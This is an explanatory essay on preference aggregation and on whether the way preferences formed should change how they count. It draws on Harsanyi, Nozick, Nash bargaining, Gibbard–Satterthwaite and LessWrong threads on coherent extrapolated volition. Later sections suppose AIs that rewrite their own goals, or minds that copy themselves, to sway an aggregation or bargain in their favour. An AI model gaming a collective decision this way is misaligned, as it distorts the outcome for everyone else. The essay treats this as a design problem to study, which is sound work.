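# Should the way people's values were formed affect how they are combined?

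## Combining people's preferences, with or without their history

Preference aggregation is the combining of many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Elections do this, and so do the calculations economists use to compare public policies. An aggregation rule is a procedure for doing it, and most of the rules that economists study use only people's current preferences. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, writes that social choice theory, the formal study of such rules, assumes that preferences are given and that the political process does not change them. But people come to want things in different ways. One man wants to be a nurse because he looked after his mother and liked the work, another because a recruiter spent a month persuading him. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a difference should ever affect how a preference counts.

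### Preferences, utility functions and their scale

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and relates two things.

Suppose Ana's town is going to build a park, a library or a stadium, and she ranks them in that order. Her ranking doesn't show whether she likes the library almost as much as the park or barely more than the stadium. We can find out by offering her gambles. We assign the park 1 and the stadium 0, then ask her to choose between the library for certain and a lottery that yields the park with some probability and the stadium otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of the park is 80%, the library gets 0.8. As long as her preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, she always prefers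 the gamble with the higher average number. These numbers make up her utility function.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. The numbers 100, 80 and 0 would describe Ana's preferences equally well, and so would 30, 28 and 20. Multiplying the whole function by a positive number or adding a constant to it, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change Ana's choices. So "Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1" has no meaning until somebody puts Ana's and Ben's numbers on one scale.

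Utility numbers also don't measure pleasure, although "utility" once meant that. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi retells the story of Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment. Freud's utility function therefore ranks a clear mind with severe pain above a clouded mind with less pain.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

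Harsanyi also produced the best-known argument for adding utilities up. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reprint an essay in which he restates the theorem, which he had proved in 1955. He assumes that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them, and that the same holds for the moral preferences of whoever is judging on behalf of everyone. He then adds a Pareto condition: if at least one person prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, X is morally preferable. From these premises it follows that the moral ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

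W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight a greater than zero.

W is the value of an option for the group, U₁ is the first person's utility function, and a₁ is the weight on it.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi gets equal weights by adding a symmetry premise, which requires equal treatment of different individuals. He also argues for them on the grounds that a rational person with the same chance of ending up as any member of a society would choose the society with the highest average utility. Both arguments need a common scale for different people's utilities. If we rewrite Ana's utilities as 10, 8 and 0 and cut her weight to a tenth of what it was, W stays the same. Whether she has "equal weight" therefore depends on which of two equally good descriptions of her utilities we started from. Harsanyi's solution is to compare people directly, by imagining oneself in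 another person's position with that person's tastes and upbringing.

His three original premises also don't require the weights to depend only on the present. They concern one set of utility functions at a time, so a person's weight could depend on how they acquired their preferences, as long as it stays above zero.

Others set the scale by normalisation, which applies a fixed rule to make different people's utility functions comparable. Range normalisation gives everyone's best option 1 and everyone's worst option 0. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the resulting rule, relative utilitarianism, from Harsanyi's premises plus an axiom of impartiality for cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Variance normalisation rescales each function so that its variance across the options is 1, which requires some assumption about how probable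 the options are. It gives less influence than range normalisation does to people who put every option at one extreme or the other, so people gain less from making their own preferences more extreme to sway the result.

John Nash's bargaining solution needs no common scale. It measures each person's gain over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if people fail to agree. The solution is the option with the largest product of gains. Doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles every product, so the same option still has the largest one.

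### Present-state and historical rules

All these methods work from a table of utilities at one moment. The best-known statement of the idea that this might be too little information comes from an argument about property. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) divides principles of justice into end-state and historical ones. To apply an end-state principle, one needs to know only who has what. A utilitarian who prefers whichever distribution has the greater sum of utility holds such a principle, and Nozick puts all of welfare economics in the same category. To apply a historical principle, one must also know how people got their holdings. For example, stolen goods do not belong to the thief, even though the final distribution would have been the same if his victims had given them to him.

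If we replace holdings with preferences, the contrast is between two kinds of aggregation rule. Under a present-state rule, the result depends only on people's current preferences, so two towns with the same table of utilities get the same building. A historical rule also takes into account how those preferences formed, so the two towns may get different buildings.

Two of Nozick's refinements also apply to preferences. A principle that evens out people's shares over a lifetime is still unhistorical in his sense, because it only uses more tables. Similarly, a rule that averages a voter's wishes over ten years uses old preferences without using their causes. A principle can also require information from outside the table without being historical, as in Nozick's example of distribution according to IQ. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, complains that by the end of the discussion Nozick's two categories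 have become three or perhaps four, and are hard to keep apart. For preferences, however, the distinction is clear enough, because it depends on whether the cause of a preference can change the result.

The parallel with property is loose in one respect, because a stolen watch can be returned to its owner, but a desire that an advertiser put into someone's head had no previous owner. Nozick shows little interest in where wants come from. In his most famous example, a million people each pay an extra 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with $250,000. Nozick asks whether the payments were voluntary and whether the fans were entitled to their money, but he takes their excitement about Chamberlain as given. Evidently, one can judge property holdings strictly by their history and still accept preferences without asking how they were formed.

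### Content, information and origin

There are several reasons for refusing to count a preference, and most of them have nothing to do with its history.

One reason to exclude a preference can be its content. Harsanyi, in the essay that Sen and Williams reprint, excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum. He holds that morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts an example of Amartya Sen's that makes the same point with utilities. In one society the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Each person has the same utility in both societies, so anyone who judges by utility alone must rank the societies equal. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*,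 proposes handling such cases by cleaning up the preferences before adding them, and thinks it premature to abandon utility for a theory of rights. Chang quotes his term for this, "input filters".

Filters of this sort are hard to specify. Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. It can't be enough that satisfying the preference frustrates someone else, since that happens in any competition. They also point out that a person's utilities get their scale from one integrated set of preferences, so the scale may not hold once the malicious parts are removed. Whatever its merits, laundering doesn't require knowing how preferences were formed, since the filter excludes a sadistic wish whether the person was born with it or acquired it in the army.

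Lack of information is another ground. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi would count Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, which is for A. Vita (2000), in *Individual preferences and social justice*, suspects that this allows disguised paternalism, since officials will be tempted to conclude that people's "true" preferences match official policy. Even with better information, history still influences what people want. Harsanyi says that fully informed people would still want different things because their inborn drives, experiences and social influences differ. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, likewise hold that what people want sometimes changes fundamentally without their learning anything about something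 they already wanted.

Elster distinguishes the origin of a preference from its content. He judges whether a preference is moral by what it is for, and whether it is autonomous by how it formed. An admirable desire may therefore not be autonomous, for example if it comes from a drive to be like one's neighbours. Elster admits that he cannot define autonomy positively. He instead lists causes, including conformity, that he thinks prevent a preference from being autonomous, and this list is open to dispute.

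Harsanyi also comes close to using the origin of preferences. He refuses to count "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's wish to wash his hands repeatedly, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. He excludes them because he thinks they are not real preferences. An objection based only on origin applies to preferences that are real, informed and harmless in content but were formed in the wrong way.

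### Four ways to use a preference's history

Ana's neighbours Ben and Cal also have a say in what the town builds. A company that would sponsor the stadium has run a campaign that reversed Cal's preferences. The campaign made no false statements and relied on music, repetition and free scarves, so there is no error for better information to correct. Each person's utility function is already scaled from 0 to 1.

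| | Park | Library | Stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cal now | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Cal before the campaign | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A present-state rule that adds the utilities picks the stadium. Someone who objects to the campaign could design a historical rule that excludes Cal's preferences or reduces their weight. A historical rule could also replace them with his counterfactual preferences, the ones he would have had without the campaign. The baseline is then the situation without the campaign, and Cal's earlier preferences can stand in for the counterfactual ones if nothing else would have changed his mind in the meantime.

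| Treatment of Cal's preferences | Park | Library | Stadium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as they are | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Stadium |
| Halve their weight | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Stadium |
| Exclude them | 1 | 1.3 | 1 | Library |
| Restore the earlier ones | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Park |

The remaining option is to count Cal's preferences in full, so that the stadium still wins, but to make him pay a larger share of the difference if it costs more than the park. This seems more sensible for a taste someone deliberately cultivated than for one a sponsor gave him, where it seems better to charge the sponsor.

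Even with only three people and one suspect campaign, any of the three buildings can win, depending on how Cal's preferences are counted. Agreeing that the campaign was objectionable does not settle what to do about it. If Cal's weight is halved, the stadium still wins, because the library overtakes it only when his weight falls below 0.375. Excluding him leads to the library, which he cared little for before the campaign and cares little for now. Restoring his earlier preferences leads to the building he now likes least.

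The aggregation rule also matters. Variance normalisation, with the three options equally probable, gives the same four choices as the table. The Nash solution, with each person's worst option as the disagreement point and no lotteries between buildings, always selects the library, because the park and the stadium each leave someone with a gain of zero. Cal's history then makes no difference.

The treatments also differ in how far they depart from Harsanyi's theorem. A reduced weight is compatible with it. Exclusion sets the weight to zero, which breaks Harsanyi's Pareto condition: if only Cal cares which of two sites the stadium occupies, the rule cannot favour the site he wants. Substitution can break even the weak Pareto principle, which Chang states as requiring that x be socially preferable to y whenever everybody prefers x to y. Suppose Ana and Ben came to prefer the stadium slightly,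 at 0.6 against 0.5 for the park. All three would then prefer the stadium, but a rule that restored Cal's old preferences would rank the park above it by 2 to 1.2.

### Preference autonomy as the default

The usual starting point is to count Cal's preferences as they are, however they were formed. Harsanyi calls the underlying principle preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he writes, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

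In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives two reasons for defining people's interests by their own values. The first is moral: asking a competent adult to live by other people's values would be an unacceptable imposition. The second, which he considers more fundamental, is that an observer has no rational grounds for defining another person's interests by the observer's own values. Harsanyi finds it hard to imagine what an argument for doing so would look like. He gives the example of Peter, a gifted young man who chooses history over mathematics. A critic may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, but saying that mathematics is the intrinsically higher calling gives Peter no reason to choose it if he does not care about that.

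Vita, who ultimately rejects the principle of preference autonomy, explains its appeal with an example. An official has one basket of goods to give to one of two people in similar circumstances, one of whom drinks and might trade the basket for alcohol. Preference autonomy bars the official from deciding on the ground that temperance is better than drunkenness, and most people do not want officials to have that sort of discretion over them. Elster imagines a social choice theorist raising the related worry that any institution with the power to weed out bad preferences would be taken over by people who wanted that power for themselves, which would be worse than leaving the bad preferences in place.

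Sen and Williams present the intuitive case for utilitarianism as the idea that it must be sensible to bring about what people want. They use this idea to object to Harsanyi's corrections to people's preferences. If policy follows the preferences people ought to have, and people never come to have them, the correct policy may leave everyone dissatisfied. The objection is at least as strong against a historical rule that gives Cal a park he no longer wants.

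Harsanyi's two reasons are weaker objections to historical rules than they may seem. Both are reasons not to replace Cal's values with an observer's. But a rule that restores Cal's earlier preferences requires no opinion about parks and stadiums, since those preferences were his own. The dispute is then over which of his preferences should count, and respect for his own wants does not settle that by itself. Harsanyi counts only a person's present preferences when measuring utility, leaving out past and future ones, to avoid the difficulties that arise because desires change over time. That is a reason of theoretical convenience, and it is weaker than his objection to imposing values. Still, Cal as he is now will live beside whatever the town builds, so anyone who wants to set aside his present preferences has to show what was wrong with the way he acquired them, and why the remedy should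 fall on him.

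## Preferences changed in order to sway the result

Cal did not set out to have his mind changed, but people can also change their own preferences on purpose because they know how a rule will use them. Present-state rules sometimes reward this.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay share a house and are choosing between a dog, a cat and no pet. They rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 (range normalisation) and add them up.

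| | Dog | Cat | No pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fay | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1 |

The cat wins, though Dora would rather have a dog. So she spends a month looking after her aunt's bad-tempered cat, and comes home liking the idea of a cat half as much, at 0.3. The cat's total drops to 1.8 and the dog wins. Dora hasn't lied to anyone. The dog comes first in both her old and new preferences, so she has done well by both, and she won't be living with the animal she now likes less. Under variance normalisation, if the three options are equally probable, the same change still switches the result from cat to dog.

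Fay can do this too. She wants the cat, so she teaches herself to like dogs less, lowering her score for them from 0.9 to 0.5, and the cat wins again by 1.8 to 1.5. Dora then gives up liking cats altogether, which makes it a tie at 1.5. Fay gives up liking dogs altogether, the cat wins by 1.5 to 1, and Dora can do nothing more. The house ends up with the pet it would have had anyway, but Dora, who used to quite like cats, now sees a cat as no better than no pet. Members of a political party do something similar, whether or not they mean to, when they talk each other into seeing every compromise as no better than defeat.

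### Splitting a dollar

Bargaining solutions reward a different change. Gus and Hana have to agree on how to split a dollar, and they get nothing if they fail. If each person's utility is proportional to the money they receive, the Nash solution gives them 50 cents each. Now suppose that Gus's utility is the square root of his share. This makes him averse to risk: he is indifferent between 25 cents for certain and an even chance of the whole dollar. If x is his share, the Nash solution is the x that maximises

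√x · (1 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so Gus gets a third of the dollar and Hana gets two thirds. At an even split, one more cent for Gus would raise his utility by about 1% but lower Hana's by about 2%, so moving money from Gus to Hana increases the product until the two percentages are equal.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. As Rausser and Simon restate it in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), someone who is more risk-averse across the whole range of outcomes gets worse terms from any given opponent. The result also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Under that solution Gus gets about 38 cents. He therefore has a reason to become less risk-averse. If his utility became proportional to money, his share under the Nash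 solution would rise by about 17 cents.

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that the theorem depends on the parties bargaining over riskless outcomes, such as fixed sums of money. When the possible agreements include gambles, a more risk-averse person sometimes does better. Rausser and Simon add that only some kinds of risk aversion weaken a bargainer. Gus does worse because he fears risks that might leave him with no deal, or with a deal almost as bad as none. Rausser and Simon prove that for any bargainer there could be another who is more averse to every other risk and still gets better terms from every opponent.

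So Gus should stop caring about the difference between a poor deal and no deal, but he doesn't need to become bold in general. At the extreme, he might care only about getting at least 70 cents. If we leave lotteries aside, the Nash solution then gives him exactly 70, because any smaller share makes the product zero and any larger one only takes money from Hana. The economist Thomas Schelling studied moves of this kind, in which people improve their position by making some outcomes worse for themselves, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. Such moves are dangerous when both sides make them. If Hana also comes to care only about getting at least 70 cents, no split satisfies them both, so the product is zero for every split and the Nash solution can't select one.

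### Lying and really changing

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is about voters lying about their preferences. It covers any voting rule that picks one winner without using chance and has at least three possible winners. Unless a single voter always gets their way, there is some situation in which a voter does better by reporting a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballot, including ones on which people write down utilities.

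A machine that could read minds would prevent false reports, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to sway the result. If Dora could have won under a present-state rule by falsely reporting 0.3 for the cat, she can also win by changing her preferences so that 0.3 is her true value. Whenever the theorem guarantees that someone could gain by lying, it also guarantees that they could gain by changing their preferences, at least if we measure the gain by the preferences they started with.

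Lying about her preferences still differs from changing them in two ways. Lying is less risky for Dora, because if Fay outmanoeuvres her, she still gets a cat she likes. And a lie detector can't catch Dora if she has really changed. She then has the same preferences as someone who dislikes cats after being bitten, holds them just as sincerely, and differs only in how she came to have them.

This reason for using a historical rule doesn't depend on any view about which preferences are authentic. There may be nothing wrong with disliking cats, or even with teaching oneself to dislike them. The problem is that a rule that gives people more for disliking compromises will produce people who dislike compromises. How serious this is depends on how easily people can change their preferences. Most can't change their tastes at will, though they can often choose company and habits that will change them.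 A computer program able to edit its own goals could do it much more easily, which is one reason the problem has attracted people who think about AI.

### Armstrong's model and the objection to it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. Roughly, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as far as their wishes would then agree. The LessWrong forum user crazy88 and a co-author argue that CEV has much in common with ideal advisor theories in moral philosophy, on which what is good for someone is what a better-informed version of that person would recommend.

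Stuart Armstrong (2011) offered a simple model of CEV in *CEV-inspired models*, because people on LessWrong were arguing about what CEV would do without a definite version of it. He thought even a bad model would be an improvement, since people could then fix it. In his model, the AI first calculates what each person would choose in many hypothetical situations. Some of these choices will be inconsistent, as when someone prefers a dog to a cat, a cat to no pet, and no pet to a dog. The AI then works out which consistent set of preferences the person would pick if asked to resolve the inconsistencies. Finally, it scales each person's utilities by range normalisation, from their worst case (the AI working entirely against them) to their best (the AI doing exactly what they want), and adds everyone's utilities together.

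This last step applies the housemates' rule to all of humanity. A commenter objected that it wasn't stable, because anyone who expects the AI to analyse their utility function this way has an incentive to "clip or flatten the ends" of it. Suppose someone's scale runs from human extinction at 0 to paradise at 1, and every outcome the AI is at all likely to bring about lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If this person stops caring about differences above 0.6 and below 0.5, normalisation stretches the remaining range to fill the whole scale, so their preferences about the likely outcomes count for ten times as much.

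Another comment in the thread shows that attitudes to outcomes nobody wants can have the same effect. Alice and Bob both like cookies, and Bob also hates whippings. If a whipping is nine times as bad for Bob as a cookie is good, a cookie takes up only a tenth of his scale. Alice doesn't mind whippings, so a cookie takes up all of hers. The AI will therefore favour Alice when it hands out cookies, even though nobody will be whipped. A reply suggests normalising only over the Pareto boundary, which is the set of outcomes that can't be improved for one person without making things worse for another. That removes the bias towards Alice, and Bob no longer has anything to gain by ceasing to hate whippings. It doesn't solve the housemates' problem, because getting a dog, getting a cat and having no pet are all on the boundary.

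One commenter suspected that every scheme which ignores the causal origins of people's utility functions has this flaw, and wondered whether something like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applied. It does, except for dictatorships, rules that use chance, and choices between only two outcomes. But that doesn't mean a rule has to take into account where all of people's values came from. As the next reply pointed out, everyone's values have causal origins, including evolution. It would be enough to cancel the effects of decisions people made because of how they expected the aggregation to respond. Someone else liked the idea but asked how far back to go, and whether children should benefit if a parent altered their utility functions in the womb.

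### Can a rule cancel only the strategic part?

Under this proposal, Dora's dislike of cats counts in full if it comes from a bite. If she acquired it to influence the vote, the rule uses her counterfactual preferences, the ones she would have had if she had expected her preferences about pets to make no difference. This requires much less investigation than tracing the full history of her tastes. The rule can also handle mixed motives. Perhaps Dora looked after the cat partly to influence the vote and partly because her aunt was in hospital. There may be no good answer to which was her real reason, but there may well be an answer to whether she would have looked after the cat anyway.

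The proposal also has an advantage over restoring Cal's old preferences, which gives him a park he no longer wants because of something a sponsor did to him. If Dora knows about the rule in advance, she has no reason to spend a month with an unpleasant cat to sway the vote, so the preferences she has will seldom differ from the ones that count. If she does it anyway, she bears the consequences of her own choice.

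Applying the rule requires knowing what Dora would have been like with different expectations. An AI that can calculate what people would choose in any hypothetical situation, as Armstrong supposes, might be able to work this out, but her housemates can't. Looking at Dora's own motives isn't enough either. Her brother might have sent her to their aunt's because he wanted the house to get a dog, in which case Dora acquired her dislike innocently as part of someone else's strategy. Another comment in the thread therefore extends the inquiry to earlier agents who shaped the present one with the aggregation in mind.

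Another suggestion in the thread is that the AI could find the counterfactual preferences by working out what would have happened if everyone had believed it was going to pick a random person and do whatever that person wanted. It would then aggregate these hypothetical preferences by some better method. Under the rule people believed in, called random dictatorship, there is no point in lying. If Dora is picked, she wants her ballot to name her true favourite, and if someone else is picked, her ballot doesn't matter. One commenter doubted this, since people could exaggerate to pull the result their way. Exaggerating works when a rule averages people's requests, for instance to set a thermostat, but not when it picks one request at random.

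Random dictatorship is a poor way to actually make decisions. It would give the housemates a one-in-three chance of each option. By their original preferences, that lottery is worth 0.53 to Dora, 0.5 to Emil and 0.63 to Fay, while getting the cat for certain is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 1. The suggestion is therefore only to imagine that people expected random dictatorship.

Even as a thought experiment, it has problems. It removes Dora's incentive to change her own opinion of cats, but not her incentive to change Emil's opinion of dogs, because winning him over would raise the dog's chances from one third to two thirds. So the imaginary preferences could still result from strategy. They could also be distorted in a new way, because someone who expects other people to decide two times out of three has a good reason to learn to like what they like. The imaginary Dora might therefore be fonder of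 cats than the real one.

A separate LessWrong discussion, about fair bargaining between AIs that can rewrite their own goals, produced two more ideas. One is to calculate in advance how all the participants would want to modify their utility functions, apply the original rule to the modified functions, and adopt the result, so that nobody needs to carry out the modifications. The new rule might lack some of the old one's attractive properties, but the proposal's defence is that the old rule never really had them, because people would have gamed it. This works well for the housemates. The cat wins if the contest between Dora and Fay runs to its end, and calculating this in advance would let Dora keep her affection for cats.

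But what one person wants to change depends on what the others change, as a reply pointed out, and the process may have no unique stopping point. In the dollar game, suppose Gus cares only about getting at least 70 cents and Hana only about getting at least 30. Neither can then gain by changing their preferences differently. The same is true of 60 and 40, or 10 and 90, so the calculation doesn't determine how to split the dollar.

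A more basic objection is that the new rule still uses people's preferences to pick a winner. If it uses the preferences they have at the time of the decision, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it as much as to the old rule. Dora may be able to gain by changing her preferences before the calculation starts, because the modifications the rule attributes to Emil and Fay depend on the preferences it attributes to Dora.

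The other idea from that discussion is to judge by a "prior" utility. If an AI adopts a goal because it will do well in a particular negotiation, it must have had some way of choosing that goal, and would have chosen another in other circumstances. On this view, the rule should use whatever guided that choice. This seems right in Dora's case, because her plan to dislike cats if doing so would get her a dog makes sense only in light of her original 1, 0.6 and 0. For an AI with a record of its earlier code, it might even be possible to look up the prior utility. But most people's preferences don't come from a plan, and people never decided what to want independently of all circumstances. The idea suits deliberate and recent changes, but the simpler proposal of cancelling strategic decisions already handles those.

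A last suggestion from the *CEV-inspired models* thread is to let the aggregate decide. A crude first version of CEV would determine, among other things, how a second version should treat people who modify their preferences to game the system. The second version would help design a third, and so on. The commenter who proposed this worried that the end point might depend on the starting point, with interest groups promoting whatever general outlook favoured them. For example, if Dora can change how she feels about cats in order to win, she could also change how she feels about people who do that.

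### The sibling who cares too much

The rules so far have rewarded people for becoming less accommodating. Some rules also penalise people for becoming kinder. Another case from LessWrong concerns five siblings, who each have personal preferences and also care about how well the others' preferences are satisfied. Four of them give each sibling's utility a weight of 0.1, while the fifth, Primus, gives it 0.2. Assume their utilities are on a common scale.

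Everyone's utility now depends on everyone else's, so we have to solve for all five at once. Ray and Vohra (2018), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study games with this structure and call a game coherent if the equations have a single bounded solution whatever the players do. If two lovers care only about each other's utility, for example, any pair of equal numbers solves the equations, so the game isn't coherent. The siblings' weights are small enough that their equations have exactly one solution.

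Write p for someone's personal utility, U for their total utility and T for the sum of all five totals. For Primus, U = p + 0.2(T − U), which gives U = (p + 0.2T)/1.2. For each of the others, U = (p + 0.1T)/1.1. Adding the five equations and solving for T gives

T = 1.77 p₁ + 1.94 (p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅),

where p₁ belongs to Primus. If the family maximises the sum of total utilities, his personal preferences get less weight than anyone else's. With equal concern all round, each sibling would have 20% of the influence. Primus has 18.6% and the others have 20.3% each. Selfishness pays in the same way. If Primus also cared at 0.1 and one of the others stopped caring about the rest of the family, that sibling's share would rise to 21.6%.

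The result would hardly change if the siblings cared only about each other's personal preferences, and not about each other's concern for the rest of the family. This would remove the bias in the original version, where each of the other four indirectly cares less about Primus than about the remaining three. But Primus's personal preferences would still get a weight of 1.4, against 1.5 for each of the others, and his share would rise only to 18.9%. This is because he has four siblings who care about him at 0.1, while each of them has three who care at 0.1 and one who cares at 0.2. To make the weights equal, the family would have to leave everyone's concern for others out of the sum, which would ignore something Primus really wants.

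The argument for protecting Primus treats utilitarianism as a coalition that people join. Suppose two people agree to adopt the average of their utility functions. If both start out selfish, each one's personal preferences get half the weight. If one of them already cares equally about both, the average gives that person's own preferences a quarter of the weight and the other person's three quarters. The altruist would have done better to stay selfish until the deal was done. On this view, an agent existed "before" altruism and chose to care about other people's interests, and a fair rule shouldn't make that agent regret the choice.

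A commenter replied that the loss is correct. If Primus cares about his siblings, then helping them already gives him part of what he wants, so the group can do less for him directly. The commenter was willing to reward people who come to care about others as a strategy for cooperation, but saw no reason to reward people who simply care.

The reply is right that a sum of preferences should include Primus's generous ones, but it doesn't show that he has nothing to complain about. Once we solve the equations, his total utility gives his personal preferences three and a half times as much weight as any one sibling's. Although he is the most altruistic member of the family, he would prefer an equal share of the influence.

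Whether Primus has a claim to it seems to depend on how he became so generous. If he has always been this generous, it is hard to find an earlier, less altruistic Primus to whom the family could be unfair. If he deliberately made himself more caring because he expected the others to do the same, and they didn't, they are benefiting from his half of a bargain. The table of utilities is the same in both cases, but a family that wants its members to make such bargains has reason to treat the Primus who changed himself as if he still cared at 0.1. The housemates had the same reason for treating Dora as if she still liked cats.

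### Creating people who agree with you

Dora could also have left everyone's preferences alone and found a fourth housemate who wanted a dog. This isn't possible where the population is fixed, but parents create new people who tend to share their values. They do it slowly and at great expense, and the children often disagree with them. None of these limits need apply to minds that run on computers. The LessWrong post *Ideas wanted* raises the question of what would happen to "one person, one vote" if human minds could run as software and anyone could copy them.

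Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if people could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Imagine a town in which 600 people want a library and 400 want a stadium. One stadium supporter makes 201 copies of himself, and the stadium wins by 601 votes to 600. Every voter votes sincerely, and nobody has changed their mind.

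Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator and his copies, 202 in all, might have to share his one vote. The library would then win by 600 to 400, as before. They also discuss limiting creation itself, either by requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to support their offspring or by having the state issue a limited number of permits. A bond would make voting-clones more expensive, but it wouldn't stop a rich faction from buying an election. A quota would, and everyone who existed could then have a full vote, whatever their origin.

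Sharing a vote, by contrast, is a historical rule, and it seems to conflict with the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023). According to this principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. Bostrom and Shulman answer that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of copies that came from illegal mass-replication, both to remove the incentive for making them and to contain the consequences. They think that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds.

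This answer makes sense in an election, where the copies can each have a small fraction of a vote and still have a full claim to food, safety and protection from cruelty. It makes less sense for a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, where the weight on a person's utility function determines how much all of their interests count. Cutting the copies' weight to a 202nd would make their pain count a 202nd as much as other people's. A weighted-sum rule would have to discount only their views about the stadium, or prevent their creation.

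Normalisation can make the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom object to methods that give every agent an equal say based on its preferences alone, because a digital thermostat might then get as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. If so, our stadium supporter could gain influence by buying thermostats instead of copying himself.

He might also avoid the vote-sharing rule by making 201 people who are like him only in their love of stadiums. To catch this, the rule would have to depend on why he made them, as the proposal from the 2011 thread does, and not just on whether they were duplicates. But even with his motives correctly identified, the rule would mostly penalize people who had done nothing wrong. Dora can avoid any penalty by leaving her own tastes alone, whereas the copies had no say in being made. After twenty years of separate lives, some of them may well want a library,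 and each would have only a 202nd of a vote.

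## Expensive tastes and responsibility for them

The stadium supporter's copies never chose to want a stadium, whereas Dora worked at disliking cats. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a difference like this should matter, though mostly about money rather than votes. They ask whether people with expensive tastes should get more money to satisfy those tastes.

A person has an expensive taste if they need more resources than others to be equally satisfied because of it. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised the problem of such tastes in 1973, in a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour, and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret made before the phylloxera insect ruined Europe's vineyards in the nineteenth century. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, added an account of how the taste was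 formed, in which a character named Louis sets out to acquire it.

Suppose Louis and Iris share £120 a week, and at first each gets one unit of satisfaction from every pound. With £60 each, they are equally satisfied. Then Louis deliberately develops a taste for claret and plovers' eggs, and a unit of satisfaction now costs him £2. If they keep equal shares, he drops to 30 units while Iris stays at 60. If someone redivides the money so that they are equally satisfied again, Louis gets £80, Iris gets £40, and each has 40 units. Louis is worse off than when he started, but Iris has lost a third of her income because of a taste he chose to develop.

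Rawls, Dworkin and their early critics agree that Louis should get only his £60. They give different reasons, which lead to different answers about people who acquired the same taste in another way.

### Responsibility whatever the cause

Rawls would give the same answer to anyone with Louis's tastes. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, describe his theory as a division of labour. Institutions must give everyone a fair share of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. People decide what to do with their shares, so institutions should not compare how satisfied they end up. Rawls adds that citizens help form their own preferences, and that people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect. He thinks it would be unfair to give these people less to spare others the results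 of their own "lack of foresight or self-discipline."

Rawls relies on people's capacity to take responsibility for what they want, which they can have even if they didn't cause their own tastes. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) found this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls refuses to reward hard work as such, because natural ability influences how hard people try and nobody can separate the part they deserve credit for from the part due to luck. Since tastes are also partly due to luck, Cohen asks why partial responsibility for effort should earn no reward, while partial responsibility for an expensive taste brings the full penalty.

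Dworkin assigns tastes and ambitions to the person, and physical and mental powers to the person's circumstances. In his view, justice requires equal resources, which roughly means that nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's, and it requires compensation for handicaps. It doesn't require compensation for tastes, except for cravings that a person wishes he didn't have because they frustrate him and interfere with the rest of his life. Dworkin counts these as handicaps because the person doesn't identify with them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this notion of identification in his work on the will.

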